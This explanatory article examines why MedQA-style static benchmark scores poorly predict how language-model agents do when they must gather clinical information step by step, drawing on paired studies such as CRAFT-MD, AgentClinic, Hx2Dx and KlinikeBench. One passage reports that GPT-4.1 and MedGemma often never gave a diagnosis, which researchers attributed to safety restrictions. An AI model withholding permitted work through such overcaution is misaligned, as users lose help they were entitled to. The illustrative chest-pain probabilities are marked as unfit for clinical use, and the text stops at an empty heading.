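# Why static benchmark scores fail to predict performance in sequential decision tasks

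## What a case vignette supplies and a sequential task does not

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for language models, the AI systems that read and write text, are static, meaning that the model receives all the information about a case at once and gives a single answer, which the researchers check against a key. Much of the work people would like to give these models is sequential. A doctor with a new patient knows very little at the start. She has to ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, change her mind as results come in, and at some point stop looking and act. Her early choices limit what she can do later. An AI system that works this way, taking actions over several steps, is called an agent.

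High scores on static benchmarks have often been a poor guide to how well agents do on sequential tasks, though how poor, and in what sense, depends a lot on the model and the task. Medicine is a good field in which to examine this problem because doctors and psychologists had studied diagnostic error for decades before language models existed, and AI researchers could use existing medical exams as a static benchmark.

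### MedQA

That benchmark is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected its questions for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part, which people usually mean by the name, has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), with 1,273 of them in the test set. Each question has four options, because the researchers deleted one wrong option at random to stay within fair-use law. Nearly all are vignettes, short written cases in which someone has already selected and worded the relevant facts. In a sample of 100 US questions, 98 described a patient and two asked only for a fact.

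MedQA is the dataset used most often in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*). The best system of 2020 scored 36.7% on its English questions, where guessing gives 25%. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues measured 96.86% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, or 40 wrong answers out of 1,273 (2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*). The figure usually given for human experts is 87%. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the older suites of basic medical questions as mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that the questions barely separate them.

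Here is a question in the MedQA style, made up for illustration:

> A 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department because of 2 hours of discomfort behind the breastbone. It began while he was carrying shopping upstairs and has no relation to meals. He has hypertension and has smoked one pack of cigarettes daily for 30 years. Pulse is 96/min and blood pressure is 148/90 mm Hg. The lungs are clear and the abdomen is soft. An electrocardiogram shows nonspecific changes. Serum troponin is raised. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
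>
> (A) Acid reflux (B) Heart attack (C) Inflammation of the rib cartilage (D) Pneumonia

The answer is B, and a medical student would get there in seconds.

### What the writer of the vignette has already done

The writer of the vignette did most of the diagnostic work before the student began to read. The writer chose the facts, whereas a real patient might have brought up his knee, his sleep and last night's curry, and not mentioned the stairs until somebody asked. The writer also put the facts into clinical terms, so that "it feels sort of tight, here" became discomfort behind the breastbone. The writer ordered the test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and ordering that test requires already suspecting the heart. The writer also decided when to stop gathering evidence, by placing the question at the point where there was enough to answer it. Finally,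 the list of options includes heart attack, so the student didn't have to think of it.

Question writers do all this on purpose. In its guide for them, the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021), whose staff work on the USMLE, tells writers to put all relevant facts into the vignette in a fixed order, from age and place of care through symptoms and history to examination and test results. Patients in vignettes should ideally tell the truth. If they do not, the writer should supply the doctor's interpretation, because a written case lacks the cues a doctor uses to judge honesty. The NBME also warns against following real patients too closely, since their cases tend to be complicated and include red herrings. These rules are sensible for an exam because they let a board test the application of knowledge fairly, over a hundred or more questions, in one sitting.

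A vignette also leaves the candidate some sifting to do, because NBME allows some irrelevant detail. NBME reports that when the USMLE carried the same kidney question as a bare question, a short vignette and a longer one, correct answers among the weakest fifth of students fell from 90% to 82% to 66%. Scores for the strongest fifth hardly changed (99%, 98%, 98%). So even a little sorting of findings separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. But the "long" vignette was still one short paragraph, and Alaa and colleagues counted far more medical concepts in real hospital notes than in MedQA's cases. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) also criticize exam-style questions for often leaving out context a clinician would consider essential.

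The effect of listing answer options can be measured fairly directly. The NBME guide has a "cover-the-options" rule: a good question should usually be answerable with the options hidden. If MedQA followed this rule, and if models answered the way the rule intends, hiding the options should lower accuracy only slightly. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar sets, first with the options and then without. Another language model judged whether each free-text answer matched the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were hidden. Every model's accuracy dropped, by between 24 and 40 points, and the two models with special medical training dropped the most.

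Some of that drop probably arises because some questions have more than one sound answer once the options are removed. One sample question from Jin and colleagues describes a man with signs of ALS, a disease of the motor nerves, and asks what is most likely "associated with the cause" of his symptoms. The expected answer is a mutation in the gene SOD1, but without the list a model could give a different, sound answer and be marked wrong. The 31 points are therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much the models rely on the options.

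Nananukul and Kejriwal also examined whether models score well because they remember the questions. Shown only the four options, the best model could reconstruct the hidden question about 27% of the time, which is a lot for a specific clinical case. Yet for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Memory seems to help, since accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct, but a high MedQA score still mostly reflects real medical knowledge.

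Exams can also present an unfolding case, as in the NBME's sequential item sets, where two or three questions follow one patient over time. In the guide's example, a woman has a swollen knee, and the first question asks for the next diagnostic step. The correct answer is to draw fluid from the joint. The second question begins after the fluid has been drawn and gives the laboratory findings. An examinee who chose an MRI scan instead loses one mark but still receives the results of the correct test. The guide describes this as bringing the test-taker "back to baseline", and it means that a mistake on one question does not affect the next.

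Step 3 of the USMLE includes computer-based case simulations, which USMLE's *Inside Step 3 CCS* (2022) describes as dynamic and interactive, with a simulated clock that runs separately from real time. Candidates type in their own orders and must move the clock forward to get results and see the effects of treatment, according to USMLE's *computer based case simulations* page. Messages may also tell them that the patient's condition has changed. AI researchers modelled MedQA on the exam but included only multiple-choice questions, leaving out this sequential part.

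### The parts of a sequential task

The structure is easier to see in an example outside medicine. Suppose that an online shop starts showing error pages. The cause might be a faulty software release, a full disk on the database machine or an expired security certificate. This cause is the hidden state, a fact about the world that the engineer cannot see. She can take actions, such as reading a log file, checking disk space, restarting a machine or undoing the release. Each action produces an observation, which may be ambiguous, since a full disk and a faulty release can both fill the log with the same timeouts. Every action also takes time, even if only the few seconds needed to check a disk, and the shop loses sales while she searches. A restart may also erase evidence she needs. She has to decide when to stop looking and commit to a repair.

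The static version of the same problem would be a paragraph that mentions the two o'clock release and includes the three relevant log lines out of several million, followed by a question about the most likely cause.

Written out, the hidden state is *s*. At step *t* the agent picks an action *a*<sub>t</sub> on the basis of its history *h*<sub>t</sub>, the list of everything it has done and seen so far. It then receives an observation *o*<sub>t</sub> with probability P(*o*<sub>t</sub> | *s*, *a*<sub>t</sub>) and pays a cost *c*(*a*<sub>t</sub>). At a time *T* of its own choosing it stops and gives an answer *d*, which is worth *R*(*s*, *d*). Its result is

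*R*(*s*, *d*) − Σ *c*(*a*<sub>t</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the actions it took. In many tasks the actions also change *s* itself, as treatment changes a patient. Mathematicians call the general problem a partially observable Markov decision process, and they call the rule that picks each action from the history a policy.

In this notation, a static benchmark fixes the final history in advance and scores only the last step, from history to answer. It does not test the policy that would have produced that history. The last step also differs, because in a sequential task the model answers from the history it collected itself, including any gaps and irrelevant details, rather than from one that an expert assembled.

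Doctors have long described their work this way. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes its account from Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted, two pioneers of computing in medicine. In their account, a physician starts with a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions still considered possible, ideally with a probability for each), revises it as evidence comes in, uses the revised list to choose the next test, and repeats the process until the diagnosis is firm enough.

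### Three meanings of "fails to predict"

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later performance in the setting that matters. People who say that static benchmarks lack it may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who say static scores fail to predict sequential performance may mean that **the score falls**. For example, a model might get 95% on vignettes but 70% when it has to work through the same cases step by step. To show this, researchers need the same cases in both forms. A benchmark could still predict sequential scores quite well if every model lost 25 points, because one could subtract 25 from each vignette score. The hidden-options experiment came fairly close to this pattern. Scores dropped steeply, but the larger model from each company still led the smaller one on average, and the average lead grew from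 10.1 to 13.4 points.

When people say that benchmark scores fail to predict performance, they may mean that the ranking of models changes, which is a particular problem for anyone who uses the benchmark to choose a model. Alaa and colleagues matched MedQA questions with real hospital notes involving the same drug or diagnosis, and tested seven models on both. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and Llama 3 scored 54%, but on the notes GPT-4 scored 28% and Llama 3 scored 48%. They call the overall correlation modest, but it is about zero when calculated from the seven pairs of scores in their paper. The evidence is limited because seven models are few, all of them are now old, and GPT-4 did badly partly because it often gave no answer. The models also received the notes ready-made, so the ranking changed because the text was messy and there were no answer options, not because the models had to make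 a sequence of decisions. The results do show that rankings can change, and that finding this out takes a good number of models.

Or they may mean that **new kinds of error appear**, which a static test doesn't allow. Someone answering the question about the 58-year-old man can't forget to order the troponin test, order every test in the hospital, or send him home after one question. The last of these is premature closure, which means settling on a conclusion before gathering or checking enough information. Average scores can hide such errors completely, since two agents can have the same accuracy even if one orders five times as many scans. To find these errors, somebody has to read the record of what the agent did.

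### An invented patient

When the man from the sample question first walks in, all anyone knows is that he has chest discomfort. This simplified example assumes only two possible causes, a heart attack (20% probability) and acid reflux (80%). The agent can ask whether the pain comes on with exertion, ask whether it comes after meals, and order a troponin test. The table gives the probability of a "yes" or a positive result for each cause.

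| Finding | If heart attack (20%) | If acid reflux (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on exertion | 70% | 20% |
| Pain after meals | 40% | 60% |
| Positive troponin | 90% | 5% |

The numbers are illustrative and are not reliable for clinical use. The table leaves out every other cause of chest pain and the hours troponin takes to rise after a heart attack begins. It also treats the findings as independent given the condition, so heart attack patients with pain on exertion are as likely to have a positive troponin as those without it.

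An agent that immediately answers "reflux" will correctly diagnose 80 of every 100 such patients and miss all 20 heart attacks.

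## How much scores fall when the same cases are worked step by step

An agent given all three findings for each of those 100 patients does best by following the troponin result, which gives the right diagnosis for 94 of them. That is its full-information score, the score it gets when researchers give it everything it could have found by asking. An agent that asks nothing scores 80. Researchers measure this kind of difference, here 14 points, by running the same cases in both forms. The agent that asks nothing misses 18 more heart attacks but raises 4 fewer false alarms, for a net difference of 14.

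In paired experiments, language models have mostly scored 10 to 40 points lower when they worked the same cases step by step. A few models' scores fell further, and a few rose. Some of the drop comes from how researchers built the tests.

### The first paired experiments

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT-MD, which turns 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA, into conversations. One language model plays the patient from the vignette and answers in everyday words. The model under test asks questions until it offers a diagnosis, which a third model checks. The researchers tested models on both the vignettes and the conversations, with and without the four answer options. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

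| Model | Vignette, options | Conversation, options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7 | 42.6 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5 | 31.9 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

These models are now outdated, but the comparison between columns is still useful. Moving from vignette to conversation lowered GPT-4's score by 19 points, and removing the answer options lowered it by 33. In every row, removing the options accounts for most of the total loss, whichever change is made first. So anyone who compares a multiple-choice score with a free-text conversation score will attribute to the conversation a loss that comes mostly from removing the options.

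Johri and colleagues also tested why GPT-4 scored lower in conversation. When it had to choose from the same options after seeing only the patient's opening complaint, it scored 52.0%, compared with 62.7% when it could ask follow-up questions. Asking questions therefore closed about a third of the gap between the opening-complaint score and the vignette score. When the researchers condensed each finished conversation into one paragraph and gave GPT-4 that instead, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%. Having the facts scattered over many turns thus explains perhaps 4 of the 19 lost points. The other 15 were presumably lost because some facts never came up or lost detail in the patient's wording.

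*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested three Llama 2 models on the real hospital records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis or diverticulitis. The rules on using the data excluded commercial models such as GPT-4. Given all the information at once, the three models scored 58.8%, 67.8% and 65.1%. When they had to request each examination, blood test and scan, they scored 45.5%, 54.9% and 53.9%. Neither version offered answer options, so the loss of 11 to 13 points cannot be due to removing them. Some of the loss did come from errors in making requests, since the models broke the required format once every two to four patients and sometimes called on tools that did not exist. Even with all the information, the models did worse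 than four hospital doctors, who scored around 90% on a subset of 80 patients.

*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 15 models on 468 cases spread evenly over six areas of medicine. In one form of the test, the model read the whole record. In the other, it saw only basic details and the main complaint, and had to ask for the rest. Having to ask lowered average accuracy by 12.75 percentage points and the quality of supporting evidence by 24.36 points (the paper writes both as percentages). Average accuracy with the whole record was 48%, so the models lost about a quarter of their correct diagnoses.

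The evidence figure, which concerns how often a model supported its diagnosis with all the relevant findings, must also be in points. If it were a relative change, it would equal about 12 points, which is less than the loss in accuracy, but Zhan and colleagues found that the evidence gap was wider than the accuracy gap for most models.

Every model lost between 8 and 24 percentage points of accuracy. Three models that had tied at 53.4% with full information scored 44.9%, 39.5% and 33.9% when they had to ask for it.

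### AgentClinic

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of this type. It appeared in a journal in April 2026, but all the models in it date from 2024 or earlier. Each case uses four language-model agents. The doctor agent, which is the one under test, starts with a brief objective, such as evaluating a patient who has chest pain and palpitations. The patient agent is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis. A measurement agent holds the examination and test results and releases them on request. The moderator agent has the correct diagnosis and checks whether the doctor agent's free-text answer matches it. The doctor agent has 20 interactions, and each question or test request uses one.

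The researchers built 215 cases from MedQA-style exam questions and a second set from hospital records. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Doctor | Exam cases | Hospital-record cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 58.3 | 38.1 |
| Three human physicians | 54 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 |
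| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 24.0 |
| MedLlama3-8B | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| Meditron-70B | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| PMC-Llama-7B | 23.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The human figure is worth little, because there were only three physicians and their results varied enormously (54 ± 28.5).

Schmidgall and colleagues found that MedQA accuracy only weakly predicted accuracy in AgentClinic. In the worst case, a model's accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its MedQA score. MedQA has answer options and AgentClinic does not, and CRAFT-MD's results suggest that this difference would have caused much of the fall even without any conversation. However, the missing options don't explain the odd order of the models. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model built on Llama 3, scored 39 points more than Llama 3 70B, while GPT-4o scored 17 points less than its predecessor, GPT-4. Differences in medical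 knowledge are unlikely to be that large.

For a sample of GPT-4's cases, the researchers also counted how many of the relevant facts in the exam question came out in the conversation. On average 67% did, with 72% in the cases GPT-4 got right and 63% in those it got wrong. Missing facts clearly matter, but given a nine-point difference, they may not be the only cause of the errors.

### How much of the fall comes from the test

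One such cause is the turn limit. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of the exam cases correctly with 20 turns, but only 38% with 15 and 25% with 10, partly because it sometimes ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. Accuracy also fell when the limit was raised, to 48% with 25 turns and 43% with 30. The researchers' choice of limit therefore changed GPT-4's accuracy by up to 27 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

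The model that played the patient mattered less. GPT-4 as doctor scored 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 as the patient and 46% with Mixtral. With 215 cases, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of the difference may be chance. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) also compared three patient models for *MedRoundsQA*, using 100 cases, and accuracy stayed within 2 points. This may be because their patient models worked from a structured record and had strict rules about what to say when the record held no answer.

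Llama 3 is the clearest example of a score that depends on the set-up. It scored 41.1% when it could keep a notebook from one patient to the next, and the same when the researchers prompted it to reflect on its reasoning. That was roughly double its score without such help. One note that a doctor agent wrote for itself said that the timing and onset of symptoms can be informative. Any medical student knows this, and it was surely in Llama 3's training data. If advice of this kind can double a score, the original score was a poor measure of what the model could do. GPT-3.5, however, did worse with each of the six aids that the researchers tried.

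Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models in AgentClinic for *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*. GPT-4.1 diagnosed 1.4% of the exam cases, although it had the best score of any plain language model, 28.8%, on a set of hard medical questions in the same study. MedGemma, a model with special medical training, never gave a diagnosis in AgentClinic, and GPT-4.1 often failed in the same way. On cases with images, more than 90% of GPT-4.1's conversations ended without an answer. Liu and colleagues attributed its results to built-in safety restrictions. Whatever the reason, the 1.4% score doesn't measure GPT-4.1's ability to diagnose, and including it in a correlation between static and interactive scores would give a misleading result.

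The same researchers tested whether a more elaborate agent does better. They used OpenManus, open-source software that lets a language model plan, search the web and run code, with Llama-4 as the underlying model. Llama-4 alone scored 51.4% and OpenManus scored 48.1%. Instructions to act as a physician's assistant raised OpenManus's score to 56.5%, and encouragement to use its tools raised it to 60.3%. None of the OpenManus scores differed from plain Llama-4's by a statistically significant amount, and the best version processed almost twelve times as much text per case.

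### Paired results from late 2026

The gap persists in newer models. Mohamed and colleagues gave 15 models 1,387 cases from exams and journals, once as a complete structured record and once as a conversation of up to 20 turns, with free-text answers both times. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in the conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropping from 63.5% to 24.7%. GPT-5 also did markedly worse when it had to ask for information, according to *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026).

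The most informative comparison uses *Hx2Dx*, which Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (November 2026) built from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model playing the doctor gets a one-sentence referral and up to 50 turns, in which it can question a simulated patient or request a test. If the real doctors did that test, the model receives the real result, including any images. In the static form, the model gets the patient's whole script and every result at once. Both forms require a free-text diagnosis, and the researchers counted a partly correct one as a success. In a third experiment, they took the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the model that did best at gathering its own information, removed the final diagnosis and had the other models finish the case.

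| Model | Full information (%) | Own questions (%) | GLM's questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

Every model lost at least 24 points. GPT-6 Luna, which scored highest on complete cases, lost the most and dropped to third. The last column suggests that the weaker models' main problem was gathering information, since Llama 4 Scout's score doubled when another model had asked the questions. The experiment probably overstates the weaker models' ability somewhat, because GLM's conversations included its written interpretations of the images, and its choice of tests would have hinted at its working diagnosis.

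A similar hint inflates the full-information scores. Ravenda and colleagues note that the complete file contains investigations that may themselves point to the diagnosis. If a file includes a test for a rare parasite, for example, a doctor already suspected it. Some of the reports are also more than thirty years old, and the models may have been trained on them, which would help more when the whole case is provided. The falls of 25 to 37 points are therefore real, but they overstate the effect of poor questioning alone. The seven models also did not include any of the largest reasoning models of the time.

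*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models on 333 cases written by clinicians, with a simulated patient and a set of clinical tools. Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, by talking to the patient and choosing which tests to order. These very good results are evidence against the claim that language models cannot diagnose interactively, and old AgentClinic scores do not rebut them.

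Fang and colleagues also compared the interactive form with a single prompt for some of the models, and the usual drop did not occur in all of them. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher interactively, at 80.2%, while DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 34.5 points lower, at 29.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 46.2 points lower, at 18.0%. Their single-prompt scores, calculated from these figures, were close together at about 67%, 64% and 64%.

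The single prompt held the patient's complaint, history, medicines and allergies, but in the interactive form a model could also order tests, which may help explain GPT-5.4's gain. The DeepSeek models raised more of the topics that the clinicians considered essential than GPT-5.4 did (88% and 81%, against 74%), but they completed the required tool calls in only 14% and 9% of cases, against GPT-5.4's 53%. Their trouble may have been with operating the software, which a model also needs in order to record its diagnosis.

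*KlinikeBench* has a second, much lower set of scores, for passing a case outright. To pass, a model must also ask about every essential topic, use every required tool and respect the clinicians' restrictions on its actions. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, at 29.4%. A typical case has four topics and five tools, so a model that handled each of these nine items correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all nine right in only 39% of cases. A fairly thorough model could therefore still have a low pass rate. In *MedConsultBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.52 once the researchers enforced the rules of a clinical workflow, which also reflects stricter marking.

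The turn limit seems to matter less for these models than it did for GPT-4. On 50 of the *KlinikeBench* cases, Fang and colleagues raised the limit from 32 steps to 45, then 60, then removed it. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate went from 28% to 34%, 32% and 36%, and Claude Opus 5's from 34% to 36%, 40% and 38%. Each case accounts for two percentage points, so there may be a small benefit, but it is far smaller than the doubling GPT-4 showed between 10 and 20 turns.

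### High correlations and useless rankings

Even after falls this large, static scores could still rank the models correctly, and there is much evidence that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on very different ones. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was still 0.68. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites Ilić and Gignac, who found a mean correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models.

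When scores move together like this, one number per model can stand in for most of them. Factor analysis writes the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* as

score<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub> + remainder,

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the model's general ability, *a*<sub>j</sub> reflects how easy the benchmark is and *b*<sub>j</sub> how strongly it depends on general ability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar spirit and, as Epoch AI explains, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale.

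Sequential tasks also fit this pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found one main component that explained about half the variation in its data. SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, had a weight of 0.23 in that component, not far below the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a static set of science questions. *PACE* (2026) proposes predicting agents' scores from carefully selected cheap, non-agentic questions, on the grounds that both require the same abilities, such as planning and checking one's work.

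If all this is right, it may seem odd that a static score should ever fail to pick the better agent. The explanation is restriction of range, which means that a correlation shrinks when one looks only at cases that are much alike. Take eight invented models:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static score | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| Interactive score | 10 | 20 | 35 | 45 | 56 | 64 | 52 | 60 |

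The correlation between static and step-by-step scores is 0.98 across all eight but exactly zero across the best four, E to H. The static test easily separates A from H, but it doesn't help a buyer choose among the top four. A buyer who picked G over F for its higher static score would get a step-by-step score 12 points lower.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that interactive scores rise by *b* points for each static point, with other influences adding a random error of standard deviation *e*. If the static scores have standard deviation *σ*, the expected correlation *r* is given by

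*r*² = *b*²*σ*² / (*b*²*σ*² + *e*²).

With *b* = 0.8 and *e* = 4, roughly the values in the table, a spread of *σ* = 23 gives a correlation of 0.98. For the top four models, *σ* is only 2.2, which lowers the correlation to 0.40 with the same *b* and *e*. In a sample of four models, chance can easily reduce the observed correlation to zero.

In the real data, full-information scores track interactive scores closely across a wide range of models, but less closely within a narrow range. The correlation in *Hx2Dx* is 0.93 for all seven models and 0.37 for the top four. Zhan and colleagues tested 15 models with full-information scores from 14% to 65%, and the correlation was about 0.94, but the interactive scores of three models that had tied at 53.4% were spread over 11 points. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates will tend to show higher correlations, because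 models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

In AgentClinic, however, MedQA scores predicted performance only weakly even though the models ranged widely, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Restriction of range therefore can't explain the weak relationship, and failures to handle the format, like Llama 3's, are the likelier reason.

A general factor may also miss something specific to agents. Epoch AI's analysis found a second, smaller component that favoured models good at operating computers and other agentic tasks but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics. Several Claude models scored highest on this component and GPT-5 lowest, but the component was only borderline significant. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four, one of them for agentic ability, because one scale cannot reproduce the order of some models' results.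 However, its data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark.

MedQA scores now have an extremely restricted range. The standard error of a score near the top is about half a point, so models at 96.5% and 97% are practically indistinguishable on the exam, even if they might perform very differently when they have to question a patient for information.

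## Choosing what to ask and which tests to order

A doctor who can put rough probabilities on a patient's possible answers can work out how much a question is likely to tell her before she asks it. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a differential diagnosis with probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>.

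Entropy is zero when one condition is certain and one bit when two conditions are equally likely. The invented patient with chest discomfort has a 20% chance of a heart attack and an 80% chance of reflux, so the entropy is 0.72 bits.

Expected information gain is the average reduction in entropy from a question or test. For the question about exertion, 30 of every 100 such patients will say yes (14 with a heart attack, 16 with reflux), so a yes puts the probability of a heart attack at 47% and the entropy at 1.00 bits. The other 70 will say no, and a no puts the probability at 9% and the entropy at 0.42 bits. The average entropy afterwards is 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.59 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.13 bits. The same steps give the other two rows.

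| Finding | Chance of "yes" or positive | Heart attack if yes | Heart attack if no | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain on exertion | 30% | 47% | 9% | 0.13 |
| Pain after meals | 56% | 14% | 27% | 0.02 |
| Positive troponin | 22% | 82% | 3% | 0.44 |

The troponin test has more than three times the expected information gain of the exertion question, and the meals question has very little. A "yes" to the exertion question is useful even though it leaves the doctor less certain, with reflux going from fairly likely to nearly even odds. Expected gain is an average over possible answers, so a single answer can raise the entropy.

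*MedClarify* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent that picks its questions this way. For each candidate question, the agent prompts a language model twice, once assuming the patient says yes and once assuming the patient says no, and compares the two new differential diagnoses with the current one. It then asks the question with the largest expected gain. The probabilities all come from the language model, so a disease that never enters the model's list doesn't affect what the agent asks.

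Models without such machinery also ask reasonably informative questions, at least at first. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play Twenty Questions and tracked the entropy over the remaining candidates. The entropy fell quickly in the early turns and then often flattened, because later questions failed to separate the few similar candidates left. In a differential diagnosis, the last few candidates often need different treatments.

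### What a test is worth

Information gain treats every mistake as equally bad and every test as free. Value of information corrects both. In the notation used earlier, where *R*(*s*, *d*) is the worth of giving answer *d* when the truth is *s*, the value of a test *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(*o*) max<sub>d</sub> E[*R*(*s*, *d*) | *o*] − max<sub>d</sub> E[*R*(*s*, *d*)] − *c*(*a*).

The first term is the average result of deciding after seeing the outcome *o*, the second is the result of deciding now, and the third is the cost of the test. A test that could never change the decision has no value, however many bits of information it provides. If all errors count equally, the exertion question has no value on its own. Reflux remains slightly more likely than a heart attack even after a "yes", so the answer is "reflux" either way.

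For patients with chest pain, missing a heart attack is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose it is ten times as bad, and that the doctor has already asked about exertion. The table shows the value a troponin test then adds in each group, measured as the equivalent number of false alarms avoided per 100 patients tested, before subtracting the cost of the test.

| Patient's answer | Expected gain from troponin (bits) | Value if a miss equals one false alarm | Value if a miss equals ten |
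|---|---|---|---|
| Pain on exertion | 0.62 | 39 | 4 |
| No pain on exertion | 0.24 | 3 | 73 |

With the ten-to-one weighting, the most informative use of the test is the less valuable one. A doctor who fears a missed heart attack that much would treat everyone in the first group as a heart attack patient anyway. Trusting troponin instead would spare her 51 false alarms per 100 patients but would miss nearly five heart attacks, which count as 47. In the second group she would otherwise send everyone home, and the test would catch about eight of the nine heart attacks at the price of five false alarms. If each test cost as much as a twentieth of a false alarm, she should skip it in the first group. (Real troponin results also guide treatment, which this example ignores.)

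The cost *c*(*a*) covers more than money. A second troponin test means hours of waiting, and a CT angiogram, a scan of the blood vessels, exposes the patient to radiation and contrast dye. All questions have the same cost in Huang and colleagues' work and in most of the evaluations described so far.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, put prices on the tests, as the earlier benchmark SDBench does. They built their benchmark from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain and evaluated ten open-weight models on 400 of them. Each model starts with the triage record and the patient's history, then orders tests at US Medicare prices, such as $15 for an electrocardiogram, $45 for a blood draw and $281 for a CT angiogram. Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5.

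Spending more did not lead to better diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average grade, 3.33, and the lowest median cost, $105. Six of the ten models spent an average of $500 to $610 per patient, about the cost of ordering every recorded test once, and each diagnosed fewer than half of the patients correctly. Part of the waste came from repeatedly ordering the same unavailable test, which the medical models did most.

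But the cheapest model, Qwen3.8-27B, missed 42 of the 139 immediately dangerous conditions, while Qwen3.6-35B, at a median cost of $374, missed 34. The difference of eight patients could be due to chance, but it shows why the weighting of errors matters when choosing between agents. Diagnosing a clot in the lungs depended largely on one expensive test. Models were right in 84% of these cases when they ordered a CT angiogram and in 44% when they didn't.

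Models can learn to weigh the cost of tests. After training, the 27-billion-parameter model in *MedAction* (2026) diagnosed 70% of 100 hard cases, compared with 62% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and its tests cost about 13% less per case. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) reports a larger saving on the narrower task of detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its cost-aware planner spent 98% less than the best rival method for selecting tests and scored nine points higher.

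### EviMed

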